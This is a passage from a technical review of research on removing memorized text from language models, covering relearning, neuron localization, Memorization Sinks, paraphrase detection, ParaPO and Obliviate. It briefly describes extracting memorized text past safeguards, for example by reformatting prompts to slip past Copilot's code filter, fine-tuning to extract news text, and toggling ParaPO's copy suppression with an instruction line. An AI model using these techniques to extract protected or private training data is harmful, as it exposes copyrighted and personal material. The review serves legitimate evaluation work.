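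Evidence about long verbatim passages comes mainly from commercial chat models. Training these models to behave as assistants makes them less likely to recite training data, but it isn't the same as unlearning a chosen passage. Cooper describes experiments in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT and then extracted passages from *New York Times* articles that it had already memorized. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on some books increased their reproduction of other, held-out books. Its main measure, the share of a book covered by matching runs of at least five words, rose by a factor of 2.5 to more than 15.

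Cooper argues that this measure is invalid. Five words are too few to indicate memorization, the matches come from 100 outputs per excerpt, and the prompts contain detailed summaries that may give away the wording. The experiment also lacked a negative control to show how many matches would occur by chance. But Cooper accepts the longest copied passages, which run to hundreds of consecutive words for some books, as genuine extraction. Together, these experiments make it likely that further training can undo suppression that changes only how a model responds, but they don't show whether it would undo an edit that deletes weights, such as BalancedSubnet.

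Studies of unlearned facts and question answering have tested restoration more directly, with mixed results:

- In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent reduced the score of Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, from 78.9 to zero on the material it was meant to forget. Relearning brought it back to 78.2.
- *BLUR* (2025) found that even harmless training data partly reversed unlearning, and that data overlapping more with the removed material reversed more of it.
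- *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained an unlearned model on two of five forgotten topics and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps and only 9 of 60 after 1,000.

A low recovery rate can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on versions of Llama 3.1 8B after unlearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. Models from two methods that left general behaviour mostly intact regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy, while models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little because they could no longer perform most tasks. The same problem could arise with memorized passages, since BalancedSubnet often makes OLMo 2 produce nonsense after a memorized prefix. If the model still doesn't reproduce a passage after further training, the cause might be lasting damage instead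 of successful removal.

None of these experiments removes a passage that Pythia or OLMo memorized in pretraining and then trains the model on unrelated text. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed memorized text completely and think some would likely resurface after further training, but they didn't test this. Researchers could run a clean version of this experiment with injected text. They could edit the model that saw the passage, train it and its control twin further on the same data without the passage, and track the probability that each assigns to the suffix. If the probability rose much more in the edited model than in the control, the edit had left part of the passage in the parameters.

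## Whether memorized text can be separated from general language ability

The edits that did most to stop Pythia and OLMo from reciting passages, including BalancedSubnet and the curvature edit, also made the models worse at ordinary text. Better methods might avoid this damage, but there is an argument that no method can:

1. A model recites a passage with the same parts that it uses to predict ordinary text.
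2. An edit that stops the recitation has to change those parts.
3. Changing those parts makes the model worse at ordinary text.
4. Therefore, no edit can remove a memorized passage without harming general ability.

Huang and colleagues expect clean removal to be very difficult, especially in the best models, but don't claim it is impossible.

### Swapping internal states between twin models

Huang and colleagues tested whether models recite memorized text using the same mechanisms as ordinary prediction. They compared the paired 160-million-parameter models from their injection experiments, one trained on the injected passages (the treatment model) and one not (the control model). They started with about 2,000 tokens from 120 memorized sequences and set aside the roughly 25% that the control model could already predict.

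For the remaining tokens, the team gave both models the same prefix, copied internal states from the treatment model into the control model, and checked whether the control model produced the memorized token. It did so 85% of the time when they copied the states at the last layer, so the two models' states are largely interchangeable.

Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each position separately. To find out whether the treatment model's feed-forward part does anything special, the team compared three swaps at each layer:

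- **Swap A:** the control model receives the rest of the layer's state from the treatment model, but its feed-forward part works from its own input.
- **Swap B:** the control model's feed-forward part also receives the treatment model's input, but still uses its own weights.
- **Swap C:** the control model receives the treatment model's feed-forward output as well.

They then calculated

share = (success of B − success of A) / (success of C − success of A)

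If the three swaps worked 10%, 34% and 50% of the time, the share would be (34 − 10)/(50 − 10), or 60%. The control model's weights could then do 60% of what the treatment model's weights do for the memorized token, even though the control model had never trained on the passage. The team measured the attention parts in the same way. The share was above 50% in most layers, but about 30% in the feed-forward parts of layers 1 and 3 and the attention parts of layers 1 and 4. The team thinks these four parts probably store memorized information.

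The result supports shared machinery but is also compatible with local storage. Swap B runs the control model's weights on an input from the treatment model, and an earlier layer may already have added the memorized information to that input. A high share in a late layer would then mean only that both models process that information in the same way. The twins also started from the same checkpoint and trained on almost the same data, so most of their parts would be similar anyway.

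Swaps in individual layers could make the control model produce one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four in a row. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the state at one token of the prefix with a state from unrelated text. Some memorized tokens didn't depend on the prefix at all, such as a closing bracket that depended on the opening bracket before it. The researchers found similar patterns for 50 sequences in Pythia 6.9B, some evidence that the conclusion isn't limited to very small models.

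*Guess or Recall?* (2025) studied larger models, from Pythia 2.8B to 12B, by training neural networks to classify sequences using the models' attention weights. It concluded that a significant proportion of extractable sequences are guesses based on general language ability. This evidence is indirect because the study locates memorization by examining the classifiers, and it leaves out the models' feed-forward layers.

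### Planting a sentence and finding it again

Other researchers have looked for a small set of parts of the model responsible for recitation. Chang and colleagues built two tests of whether localization methods can find these parts. The first used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a small random set of feed-forward neurons in a new copy of the model and trained only those neurons' output weights until the copy had memorized the sentence.

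The localization methods then had to find the neurons. When Chang and colleagues had stored a passage in 0.1% of the neurons and each method could select 0.5%, the best method, Hard Concrete, found more than 80% of the neurons storing the passage in three of the four models. Random guessing would find 0.5% of them. This is good evidence that the methods can find a memory confined to a few neurons. But the researchers confined the memory themselves, so the result doesn't show that ordinary pretraining stores passages that way.

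The second test used passages that the models had memorized in pretraining. For each passage, the team switched off the neurons a method had picked, then measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly given the true preceding text. The table shows the average changes for the deduplicated Pythia 6.9B with 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons switched off.

| Method | Target passage | Other memorized passages | Perplexity |
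|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 points | −14.7 points | +0.52 |
| Slim | −48.7 points | −11.3 points | +0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 points | −4.9 points | +0.37 |
| Act | −26.8 points | −8.1 points | +0.45 |
| Random neurons | −0.2 points | −0.2 points | +0.02 |

All four methods found neurons that mattered far more to the target than to other memorized text, so storage isn't uniform, but none found neurons that served the target alone. Integrated gradients, which scores a neuron by gradually raising its activation from zero, looks the most selective, but it erased much less than Hard Concrete. Hard Concrete was about as selective as integrated gradients when it switched off only 0.1% of the neurons, which lowered accuracy by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 points on the other passages.

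In GPT-2 XL, removing one memorized postal address also damaged the model's recall of other addresses, and there was similar overlap between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues can't tell whether their method was imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. If the neurons are shared, removing one passage without damaging related ones could be harder than removing the model's general ability to recite memorized text.

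Choosing all the neurons from a single layer of GPT-2 XL, instead of spreading the same number across 47 layers, erased much less of the target passage. The exception was layer 1, where it also badly damaged the other memorized passages.

### A "memorization head" and other small targets

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) examined both the attention and feed-forward parts of GPT-Neo 125M, which had memorized 442 of the 13,450 paragraphs tested. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which computes its own weights for the earlier tokens. The gradients for memorized paragraphs pointed most strongly to head 2 in layer 1.

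This head attends mostly to rare words. The correlation between its attention and a token's frequency in the corpus was −0.97. Rare words also affected recitation. In one newsletter notice, replacing the word "email" in the prefix shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens, although it was about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest.

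They then trained the model to stop reciting, changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This removed more memorized text than changing every weight, and did less damage to the model's continuations of other text. Changing a random 0.1% didn't work. They still found it difficult to remove memorized paragraphs without altering other continuations. When Huang and colleagues later tested this kind of sparse fine-tuning with altered prompts, the model reproduced many of the passages in full. The edit had therefore interrupted recitation but left enough information in the model to reconstruct the text.

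More recent work on Pythia stopped recitation by disabling even smaller parts of the model. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* ranked parameters by how much they had helped the model learn its memorized sequences, then set the highest-ranked ones to zero. In Pythia 1B, zeroing a fraction that the paper gives as 0.00002, which would be about 20,000 of a billion parameters, stopped all exact recitation in the sample. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough.

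The smaller edits raised the loss on control text by less than 0.1 per token. That still raises perplexity by up to about 10%, which is within the range of BalancedSubnet's results. The sample had only 64 memorized sequences, and the researchers chose the parameters using those same sequences. They also say that the effects on robustness and on other predictions remain unclear. The result shows that a tiny edit can stop exact recitation from the original prefix, but it doesn't show that the edit removed the text.

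### What finding a location shows about removal

If deleting part of a model stops it from reciting a passage, recitation depended on that part. The deletion removes the passage cleanly only if the part also stored all of the passage's information and did nothing the model needs for ordinary text. An attention head that looks up passages by their rare words would not store the passages themselves. Disabling it could stop the model from reciting hundreds of passages while leaving their contents in other layers, where a different prompt might still reach them.

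Recitation can also be suppressed by editing layers far from where it seems to originate. Gradient studies and state swaps mostly point to the lowest layers as the origin, yet Merullo and colleagues suppressed most recitation in OLMo 2 by editing layers 23 to 25 of 32. The models and methods differ, but there is no reason to expect edits to work in only one part of a model.

A part of the model can be heavily involved in learning memorized text and still be a bad target for editing. In *Don't Forget!*, the highest-ranked parameters were mostly in the input embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Deleting them made both recitation and ordinary prediction collapse, so the researchers left the embeddings out of their later edits.

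### Why shared parts don't have to mean damage

Separation is impossible only if every change that disrupts the passage also disrupts ordinary text, and this doesn't follow from the passage and ordinary text using the same parts of the model. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input x by a matrix W. Adding a matrix D to W shifts the output by Dx. This edit disrupts the passage and leaves ordinary text alone if Dx is zero for ordinary inputs but not for the passage's inputs.

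For example, suppose each input to the weight matrix W is a pair of numbers (in a real model it would be thousands). All ordinary inputs are multiples of (1, 0), and the passage produces the input (0.8, 0.6). A change to W that responds only to the second number disrupts the passage and has no effect on ordinary text, even though both use W. If the passage's input were (1, 0), no such change would exist. Whether the passage can be disrupted separately therefore depends on how much its inputs overlap with ordinary ones.

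The conclusion that no clean edit exists is also too strong. The control model doesn't recite the injected passages, and there is no reason to expect it to be noticeably worse at ordinary text, so replacing the treatment model's parameters with the control model's would remove the passages cleanly. For naturally memorized text, the parameters of a model retrained without the passage could be used in the same way. The difficulty is finding such an edit without first training the comparison model.

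*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) gives evidence that memorized text is hardest to separate from general language ability when it is natural text. They trained small models on 20,000 simple children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second version, the repeated stories had random tokens attached. They tried to remove the repeated material by pruning neurons or by deleting neurons identified by integrated gradients. Removing the natural stories damaged general performance more than removing the random tokens did. Integrated gradients worked very well on the random tokens but poorly on the stories. An unlearning method that succeeds on random strings may therefore do much worse on the licences, articles and novels that people want removed.

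They also prove that, in a simplified two-layer linear model, training doesn't produce a solution that keeps memorization separate from the features used for general prediction. Gradient descent favours solutions with smaller weights, and reusing existing features takes less change than building separate ones. They conclude that removing the memorization later has to disturb the general features.

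That supports the second step of the argument but not the third. If training on a passage shifted some general features, an edit that reversed only that shift would change those features without making the model worse. The edit does damage when it can't isolate the passage's contribution from everything else the model learned.

### Training a model with removable neurons

Ghosal and colleagues therefore tried to keep memorized text and general language ability separate during training. Their first attempt divided the feed-forward neurons into two groups. Repeated stories updated only the "memorization" neurons, and all other text updated only the "general" ones. The model learned less from the data than a normally trained one, and removing the memorization neurons made it even worse, because the general neurons had adapted to their presence.

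Memorization Sinks changes the design:

1. Every sequence trains a shared set of neurons, which makes up 70% of the feed-forward neurons in the small experiments.
2. The other 30% form a pool of "sink" neurons. Each sequence has an ID that switches on a fixed selection of them, about 30% of the pool, whenever the sequence appears.
3. After training, the developer removes the whole pool.

The method relies on the fact that many texts reinforce general patterns, while a model partly forgets a repeated sequence between repetitions. In ordinary training, each repetition restores the memory throughout the network. A sequence's sink neurons are off during most training on other text, so they keep the memory between repetitions. When the sequence returns and its sinks are on, the model already predicts it well, which leaves less for the shared neurons to learn about it. Because no sink is always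 on, the shared neurons can't come to rely on one.

In the small experiments, removing the sinks raised the loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to roughly 66% of its level in a model that had not memorized them. Loss on unseen stories stayed close to that of a normally trained model. The larger experiments used models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text with some repeated stories. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on unseen ones. On unseen stories, the models did as well as or better than models trained on data without the repetitions.

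Closing half the gap in loss between memorized and unseen stories could be enough for output suppression. Suppose that unseen stories have a loss of 1.5 per token and memorized ones have a loss near zero. At 0.75 per token, the probability of a 50-token suffix is e^(−37.5), or less than one in 10¹⁶. But some stories could remain much more probable than this average implies, and the researchers measured loss instead of extraction. The result is only partial data removal, because the model still predicts the repeated stories much better than text it has never seen.

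The design also wouldn't let a developer delete one chosen passage without affecting others. If sinks are selected effectively at random, any two sequences share about 30% of their active sinks, so deleting one sequence's sinks would also remove nearly a third of every other sequence's. The method must also recognise repeated sequences during training. It still worked when 10% of repetitions had wrong IDs, but much less well at 50%. It reduced general performance more in smaller models. Ghosal and colleagues leave resistance to deliberate extraction attacks for future work.

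Memorization Sinks is therefore evidence that memorized text can be kept separate from a language model's general ability. It doesn't help remove text from Pythia or OLMo, which were trained without sinks.

### Self-training without a forget set

An experiment on finished Pythia models poses a more direct challenge. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had each model generate about 5 million tokens of text, prompted only with the start-of-text marker. They sampled at a temperature of 1.25, which produces improbable tokens more often than the model's own probabilities would. They then trained each model on its own text for 40 passes. The procedure uses no list of passages to remove and doesn't aim to reduce memorization.

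The recitation test used 50-token prefixes from 40,000 training sequences: 10,000 each from Wikipedia, the Enron emails, general web pages and GitHub code. The table shows roughly how many sequences the models recited exactly, both before and after training at the higher of two learning rates.

| Model | Text: before | Text: after | Code: before | Code: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 184 | near 0 | 1,900 | 950 |
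| Pythia 6.9B | 540 | 34 | 2,660 | 1,390 |

The paper's summary reports a drop of over 95%, but that figure holds only for the 1B model on text sequences. Most of the recited sequences were code, and both models still recited about half of those. Recitation of text and code combined fell by about 55%.

At the higher learning rate, the 6.9B model's scores rose by about 2.5 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and by 1.5 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short description. The 1B model's abilities improved briefly and then declined as training continued. At the lower rate, the 1B model improved modestly and recited moderately less, while the 6.9B model barely changed. Only the 6.9B model's results at the higher rate therefore support the claim that recitation can fall sharply without loss of ability.

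Alemohammad and colleagues measured general language ability with four multiple-choice benchmarks, which can miss damage that perplexity would show. The synthetic text was probably far from ordinary prose. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, another model in the paper, text generated at the same temperature had an average loss of about 9.1 per token under that model, or a perplexity of roughly 9,000. Repeated training on such text could easily make a model worse at predicting normal writing.

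The probability of the true continuations fell along with recitation, which Alemohammad and colleagues take as evidence that the change affects more than the output of greedy decoding. But the same fall would occur if the model had become worse at predicting all human-written text. Measuring the probability the model assigns to similar text from outside the Pile would distinguish the two explanations. The experiment is good evidence that a model can recite much less and still answer questions as well as before. Because it lacks that comparison, shifted prompts and a relearning test, it is much weaker evidence that the passages are gone or that general prediction is undamaged.

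Self-training also can't be made to spare particular texts. It might suppress a newsletter, a software licence and a national anthem, but leave the code that someone wants removed. Together with the twin models, it makes it hard to defend the claim that separation is always impossible. But neither self-training nor Memorization Sinks does what most people mean by unlearning, which is removing a chosen passage from a normally trained model and leaving its other text alone. For that task, the evidence of entanglement is still a strong practical warning, because related passages seem to share neurons, natural text is harder to remove than random strings, and no one has found a way to identify the change that retraining would make without heavy computation.

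## Whether paraphrased recall survives

An edited model that no longer recites a passage may still paraphrase it. Gradient ascent, BalancedSubnet and similar methods target a particular sequence of tokens, and most tests check for that same sequence. Paraphrased recall can escape both because the model gives the passage's specific content in different words. It is also harder to establish than recitation, because evaluators have to judge how much of the content remains and whether the model could have learned it from another source.

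### Near-copies, paraphrases and text on the same topic

In the newsletter about the Pellow Head lighthouse, the keeper counted "forty-one gulls on the gallery rail and wrote the number in the margin of the oil log". Suppose that three edited models receive the same prefix and continue it as follows:

| Kind of text | Output after "counted" | Longest shared run | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 41 gulls on the gallery railing and noted the number in the margins of the oil book | 4 words | 0.71 |
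| Paraphrase | three dozen and five seabirds along the balcony, pencilling the total next to the fuel figures | 1 word | 0.24 |
| Same topic | a dozen gulls on the lantern roof and entered the total in the weather journal | 3 words | 0.44 |

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides the length of that series by the length of the texts. Identical texts score 1.

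A five-word n-gram filter, which blocks every run of five words from the newsletter, would let all three outputs through. ROUGE-L or edit distance would catch the near-copy if the tester set the cut-off low enough. Neither helps with the paraphrase, which scores lower than the sentence that only shares its topic, so a cut-off low enough to catch the paraphrase would also catch that sentence.

Embedding similarity is the usual alternative to counting words. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This would probably bring the paraphrase closer to the original. But it would probably rate the same-topic sentence highly too, because that sentence and the original both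 describe a lighthouse keeper counting birds and writing down the total. Changing forty-one to a dozen makes little difference to the overall meaning, although the number is the detail that matters most here.

A person or a language model has to judge the paraphrase by checking its details one by one against the newsletter. Such a judge can work out that three dozen and five is forty-one and that the fuel figures are the oil log, and would reject the sentence about a dozen gulls. Judges make mistakes, and even a perfect one could establish only that the two texts have the same content, not where the model learned it.

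### What exact-match filters let through

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter to show how little memorization exact matching catches. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether it would complete a run of tokens already in the training data. If so, the model has to choose another. For the Pile, they stored runs of ten tokens that occur more than once, which took only 1.6 gigabytes.

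With the filter on, GPT-Neo still produced close copies with a spelling error, different punctuation or spacing, or "&" in place of "and". This is roughly what one would expect if the filter forces a change at one token and leaves the rest of the memorized text as the most probable continuation. Huang and colleagues later saw something similar in Pythia, which continued with the original passage when they altered words in the prompts.

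The same study tested GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant that blocks suggestions overlapping with public code by about 150 characters. Copilot did not complete a well-known function from the computer game Quake at first, but it produced the whole function with a "#" at the start of every line when the prompt was formatted that way, and with French variable names when the prompt used them. Such changes can produce a large edit distance even though the program is the same.

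To find out how much exact matching misses, Ippolito and colleagues also repeated an earlier extraction experiment without the filter. They counted an output as memorized if its BLEU score, which measures shared runs of words, was above 0.75. In the worst case, this doubled the number of sequences counted as memorized. They chose the cut-off by looking at examples and warn that it may count too many outputs or too few. The doubling is good evidence that exact tests miss near-copies, but it is no evidence about paraphrases such as the one about the three dozen and five seabirds, which would have a BLEU score near zero.

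In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) tested for copied events and characters as well as copied wording. For literal copying, they gave models 200 words from a novel and counted the outputs whose ROUGE-L score against the next 50 words was above 0.8. The near-copy of the newsletter, at 0.71, would not have counted. For non-literal copying, they gave models the beginning of a story based on an event in one of 118 copyrighted novels and asked for an original story. One language model had listed about twenty key events from a study guide to each novel, and another checked which of them appeared in the output. They separately counted stories with more than five of the novel's events and stories with more than three of its characters, excluding characters already named in the prompt.

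| Model | Literal copying | Event copying | Character copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |

The paper's abstract gives the larger model's event-copying rate as 5.9% instead of 6.9%. The smaller model almost never copies text literally, but it copies events about ten times as often as it copies text. The filter from Ippolito and colleagues reduced literal copying but not non-literal copying.

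The automatic judge was much better at identifying characters than events, with F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.76 against human annotators, where 1 is perfect. The thresholds for copying are also fairly strict. One story in the paper, written by Llama 3 70B, visibly borrows from the first Harry Potter novel, but it counts only as character copying because it has five of the book's characters and just three of its events.

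Event copying is coarser than paraphrased recall. A model can learn the plot of a famous novel from reviews, film summaries and the study guides that supplied the test's list of events, so a model that had never trained on the novel might still retell much of its plot. This matters a great deal to anyone testing whether an edit has removed the effect of one document. It may not matter to a court, because copyright in a novel can cover its plot and characters. In a 1930 judgment that *CopyBench* cites, an American court refused to limit copyright to the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations".

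### Similar outputs from Pythia after steering

Zhang and colleagues tested directly for paraphrase on Pythia 2.8B while suppressing recitation with activation steering, which adjusts the model's hidden states as it generates. They separately counted outputs that matched the training text exactly and outputs that didn't but had an embedding similarity to it above 0.8. The table adds the two shares. Its last column gives the average share of an output's four-token runs that also occur in the original.

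| Steering strength | Exact | Similar but not exact | Total | Shared four-token runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 30.7% | 84.2% | 81.1% |
| 1 | 24.8% | 35.6% | 60.4% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 14.1% | 29.9% | 44.0% | 42.5% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 25.9% | 36.6% | 36.5% |
| 15 | 8.1% | 21.8% | 29.9% | 30.7% |
| 20 | 7.7% | 19.8% | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| 30 | 4.6% | 19.8% | 24.4% | 25.6% |

Weak steering more than halved exact recitation, but the share of similar outputs rose. An exact output that changes by only a few words is then counted as similar, so this rise doesn't mean that steering increased recall. Some outputs that were already similar also fall below the threshold. The combined share of exact and similar outputs is therefore the better guide, and it fell at every step.

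These figures don't show how many exact copies turned into similar text. At strength 1, the exact share fell by 28.7 percentage points and the similar share rose by 4.9. If steering only moved outputs away from the original, at least 4.9 points of outputs went from exact to similar. It could have been all 28.7, if 23.8 points of previously similar outputs stopped being similar. On that assumption, between about a sixth and all of the lost exact copies survived in altered form. Tracking each passage separately would give the actual number.

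At the strongest setting, exact recitation is down by 91%, while the total is down by only 71%. An exact-match test would miss four out of five of the outputs that still resemble the original. A developer who looked only at exact recitation would greatly overestimate how well steering had worked.

It's less clear that the surviving outputs are paraphrases. At strength 1, exact copies account for 24.8 points of the 54.5% in the last column, so the remaining outputs must share about 40% of their four-token runs with the original on average. Real paraphrases would share very few, so many of the similar outputs are probably near-copies. For example, when the steered model in the paper reproduces a notice from a web forum that has moved, it drops "(if necessary)" from the first sentence, replaces the next sentence with a different one about logging in, and then returns to the original text.

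In a separate test with a looser similarity threshold of 0.5, steering reduced exact recitation by Pythia 2.8B from 46.1% to 8.9%. The share of outputs that were similar but not exact fell only from 42.2% to 34.1%. In a set of much smaller models, exact recitation fell from 24.0% to zero and similar outputs fell from 76.0% to 3.6%. So similar outputs don't always persist when exact recitation is reduced, though the result for the small models may not hold for models of practical use.

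Zhang and colleagues call the similarity test exploratory and say that a high score doesn't show that exposure to the passage caused the resemblance. A model given the first 32 tokens of a software licence will probably continue with more legal language about software, whether or not it has seen that licence. Some of the 24.4% left at the highest strength could be resemblance of this kind. Zhang and colleagues don't report perplexity alongside these figures, so part of the fall in similarity may come from the model writing less coherent text.

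Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, also report a sign of paraphrased memorization, in unedited Pythia models. They grouped sequences by how many tokens the deduplicated models reproduced in the correct positions, then compared the models' final hidden states across the groups. Sequences that the models had reproduced almost completely lay close to the fully memorized ones, which the paper interprets as paraphrased memorization. But an output with most of its tokens in the correct positions is already a near-copy, so the closeness is little evidence about text that conveys the same content in other words.

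Invented details make exposure easier to establish because no model could guess them. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 100 fictional customer records mixed in with mathematics problems. They counted a record as extracted if the customer's email address, phone number and account number all appeared in the output, whatever words surrounded them. With three copies of each record, 77% of the records were extracted before steering and 59% at strength 3. At strength 10 only 1% were extracted, but the model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 61% to 22%. With eight copies, 84% of the records were still extracted at strength 10, as was every email address. Checking for invented details would detect a paraphrase as easily as an exact copy, but it works only for passages that contain them.

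### ParaPO: training a model to prefer the paraphrase

Some developers want the words to go and the content to stay. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, pursue this by training a model to prefer a paraphrase of a memorized passage to the passage itself. The method has four steps:

1. Take a million documents from the web-page portion of the Pile, give the model the first 64 tokens of each, and compare its next 32 tokens with the original.
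2. Keep the 16,000 passages that the model reproduces most closely.
3. Have a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, rewrite each passage in different words with the same meaning.
4. Train the original model on the pairs with direct preference optimization, a standard method for teaching a model to favour one text over another.

For a passage x and its paraphrase y, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] − β log [π(x) / π₀(x)] )

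π is the probability that the model assigns to a text during training, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start, π and π₀ are equal, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training makes the original passage about 22,000 times less probable (a factor of e¹⁰) and leaves the paraphrase's probability unchanged, the expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the loss falls to about 0.31.

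The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so training can reduce it by making both texts less probable, as long as the original's probability falls further. Training therefore makes the paraphrase more probable relative to the original, but doesn't guarantee that the model will produce it.

The table shows the main results for Llama 3.1 8B. The web and book columns give the percentage of passages for which the output had a ROUGE-L score above 0.5. The creative-writing column gives the percentage of 11-grams in the model's own stories, poems and speeches that occur in the Pile. The last column measures the ability to quote well-known books and poems on request, which the model is supposed to keep. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a method related to gradient ascent but more stable.

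| Training | Web | Books | Creative writing | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Gradient ascent on books | 28.2 | 0.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| NPO on books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| ParaPO with random passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

Chen and colleagues summarize the unlearning results as a drop in copying from 15.6 to 0.0 on book passages, but only from 17.3 to 16.9 in creative writing. The 0.0 and the 16.9 come from different methods. NPO reached 0.0 on books, but copying in creative writing rose slightly, to 17.7. Gradient ascent reached 0.4 on books and 16.9 in creative writing. The conclusion still holds because neither method had much effect outside the books.

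Whether that counts against unlearning depends on the aim. The two unlearning methods used the book dataset as their forget set, while ParaPO never trained on those passages, so its drop to 1.6 shows that its training generalizes. Like the curvature edit, ParaPO suits a developer who wants to reduce copying of every kind, but not a publisher who wants one book removed.

ParaPO also weakens recall of text that people want the model to remember. The model's quotation score fell from 26.5 to 1.5, and its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning fell by between three and five points. Training on random passages instead of memorized ones did less damage but was much less effective on books, so the method seems to depend on the model having memorized the text it learns to avoid.

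A variant of ParaPO gives strong evidence that the memorized text stays in the parameters. Chen and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B, an instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B, with a line at the start of each example stating whether copying was allowed. When copying was allowed, they trained the model to prefer the original text to the paraphrase. Ordinary preference data made up half of the training mixture. With copying forbidden, the trained model scored 7.6 on the web passages and 10.5 on quotations. With copying allowed, the same parameters scored 16.1 and 27.5, not far from the 19.9 and 28.0 before training. The training suppresses copying in the output, and a user with access to the instruction line can switch that suppression off.

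The paper provides less evidence on whether paraphrased recall rises, falls or stays the same. Chen and colleagues ran the non-literal part of *CopyBench* on Tulu 3 8B. After ParaPO, the share of stories with at least five of a book's events fell from 2.0% to 1.2%, while the share with at least three of its characters rose from 5.9% to 6.4%. With 1,770 prompts, the counts went from 36 stories to 22 and from 104 to 113. Several prompts share the same story opening, so the results aren't independent, and differences this small could easily be chance. The paper concludes that ParaPO has a limited effect on non-literal copying. A more direct test would have given the model the openings of held-out memorized passages and checked whether it continued them with paraphrases after ParaPO.

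In the creative-writing results, the share of 11-grams in Llama 3.1 8B's stories that also appear in the Pile fell from 17.3% to 14.0%, but the share of 5-grams barely changed, from 99.0% to 98.4%. Chen and colleagues think the model may learn to stop copying a memorized passage after producing a long stretch of it. The high 5-gram share also fits Cooper's objection that five-word matches are too short to indicate memorization.

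### Obliviate: changing a token every few words

Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Obliviate*, target chosen passages rather than memorized text in general. They want a model to still know what Harry Potter is about but not reproduce the books, and they describe this aim as different from unlearning. Their method marks one token after every five in the passage and trains the model to avoid the marked tokens.

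The training target at a marked token comes from the model's own predictions. Suppose that after "wrote the number in the", the model gives "margin" a probability of 0.90, "corner" 0.06 and "back" 0.04. Obliviate removes "margin" and rescales the rest, so that "corner" gets 0.6 and "back" 0.4. The real method uses the ten most probable tokens. The model then trains towards these probabilities. At unmarked tokens, a second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions as they were. The method skips any token with a probability of 1, because the alternatives would be arbitrary.

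Russinovich and Salem first trained four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters to recite ten invented articles of about 380 words each. After unlearning with Obliviate, the longest match between output and article fell from more than 360 words to 4 or 5, even with the most successful of many prompts. In the paper's introduction, they give the figure as fewer than 12. For ten literary works that the models had memorized in their original training, the longest match fell to between 2 and 5 words.

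These figures don't rule out that the model still produced a near-copy of the article. The paper describes the measure as the longest common subsequence, which allows gaps. But two unrelated English texts of a few hundred words would share more than five words in order, even if only common ones like "the" and "of", so the measure was probably the longest unbroken run. The model would produce runs of about five words if it recited the whole article and changed only the marked tokens, at about one word in six. In a 380-word article, that would be about 63 changed words, which is consistent with the reported rise in edit distance to "over 60" words.

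Other evidence makes this reading unlikely to hold in general. In one example from the paper, the output turns into quite different text. Overlap in pairs of neighbouring words also fell sharply, whereas changing every sixth word would leave two thirds of the pairs intact. Still, the length of the longest run depends heavily on the spacing of the marked tokens. When Russinovich and Salem left 50 tokens between marked tokens instead of five, the longest match was 68 words. Anyone who uses Obliviate should therefore report both the longest run and how much of the passage's content remains.

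The claim that the model keeps the meaning rests on four general benchmarks. The paper reports a loss of less than 1% on each, although its results show Qwen 2.5 7B dropping from 70.6% to 68.5% on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. None of the benchmarks tests knowledge of the passages themselves, so they show that the model still works but not that it still knows the content. Russinovich and Salem accept that a determined user could probably extract the content with a series of yes-or-no questions. They would consider this, like a paraphrase, consistent with the method's purpose.

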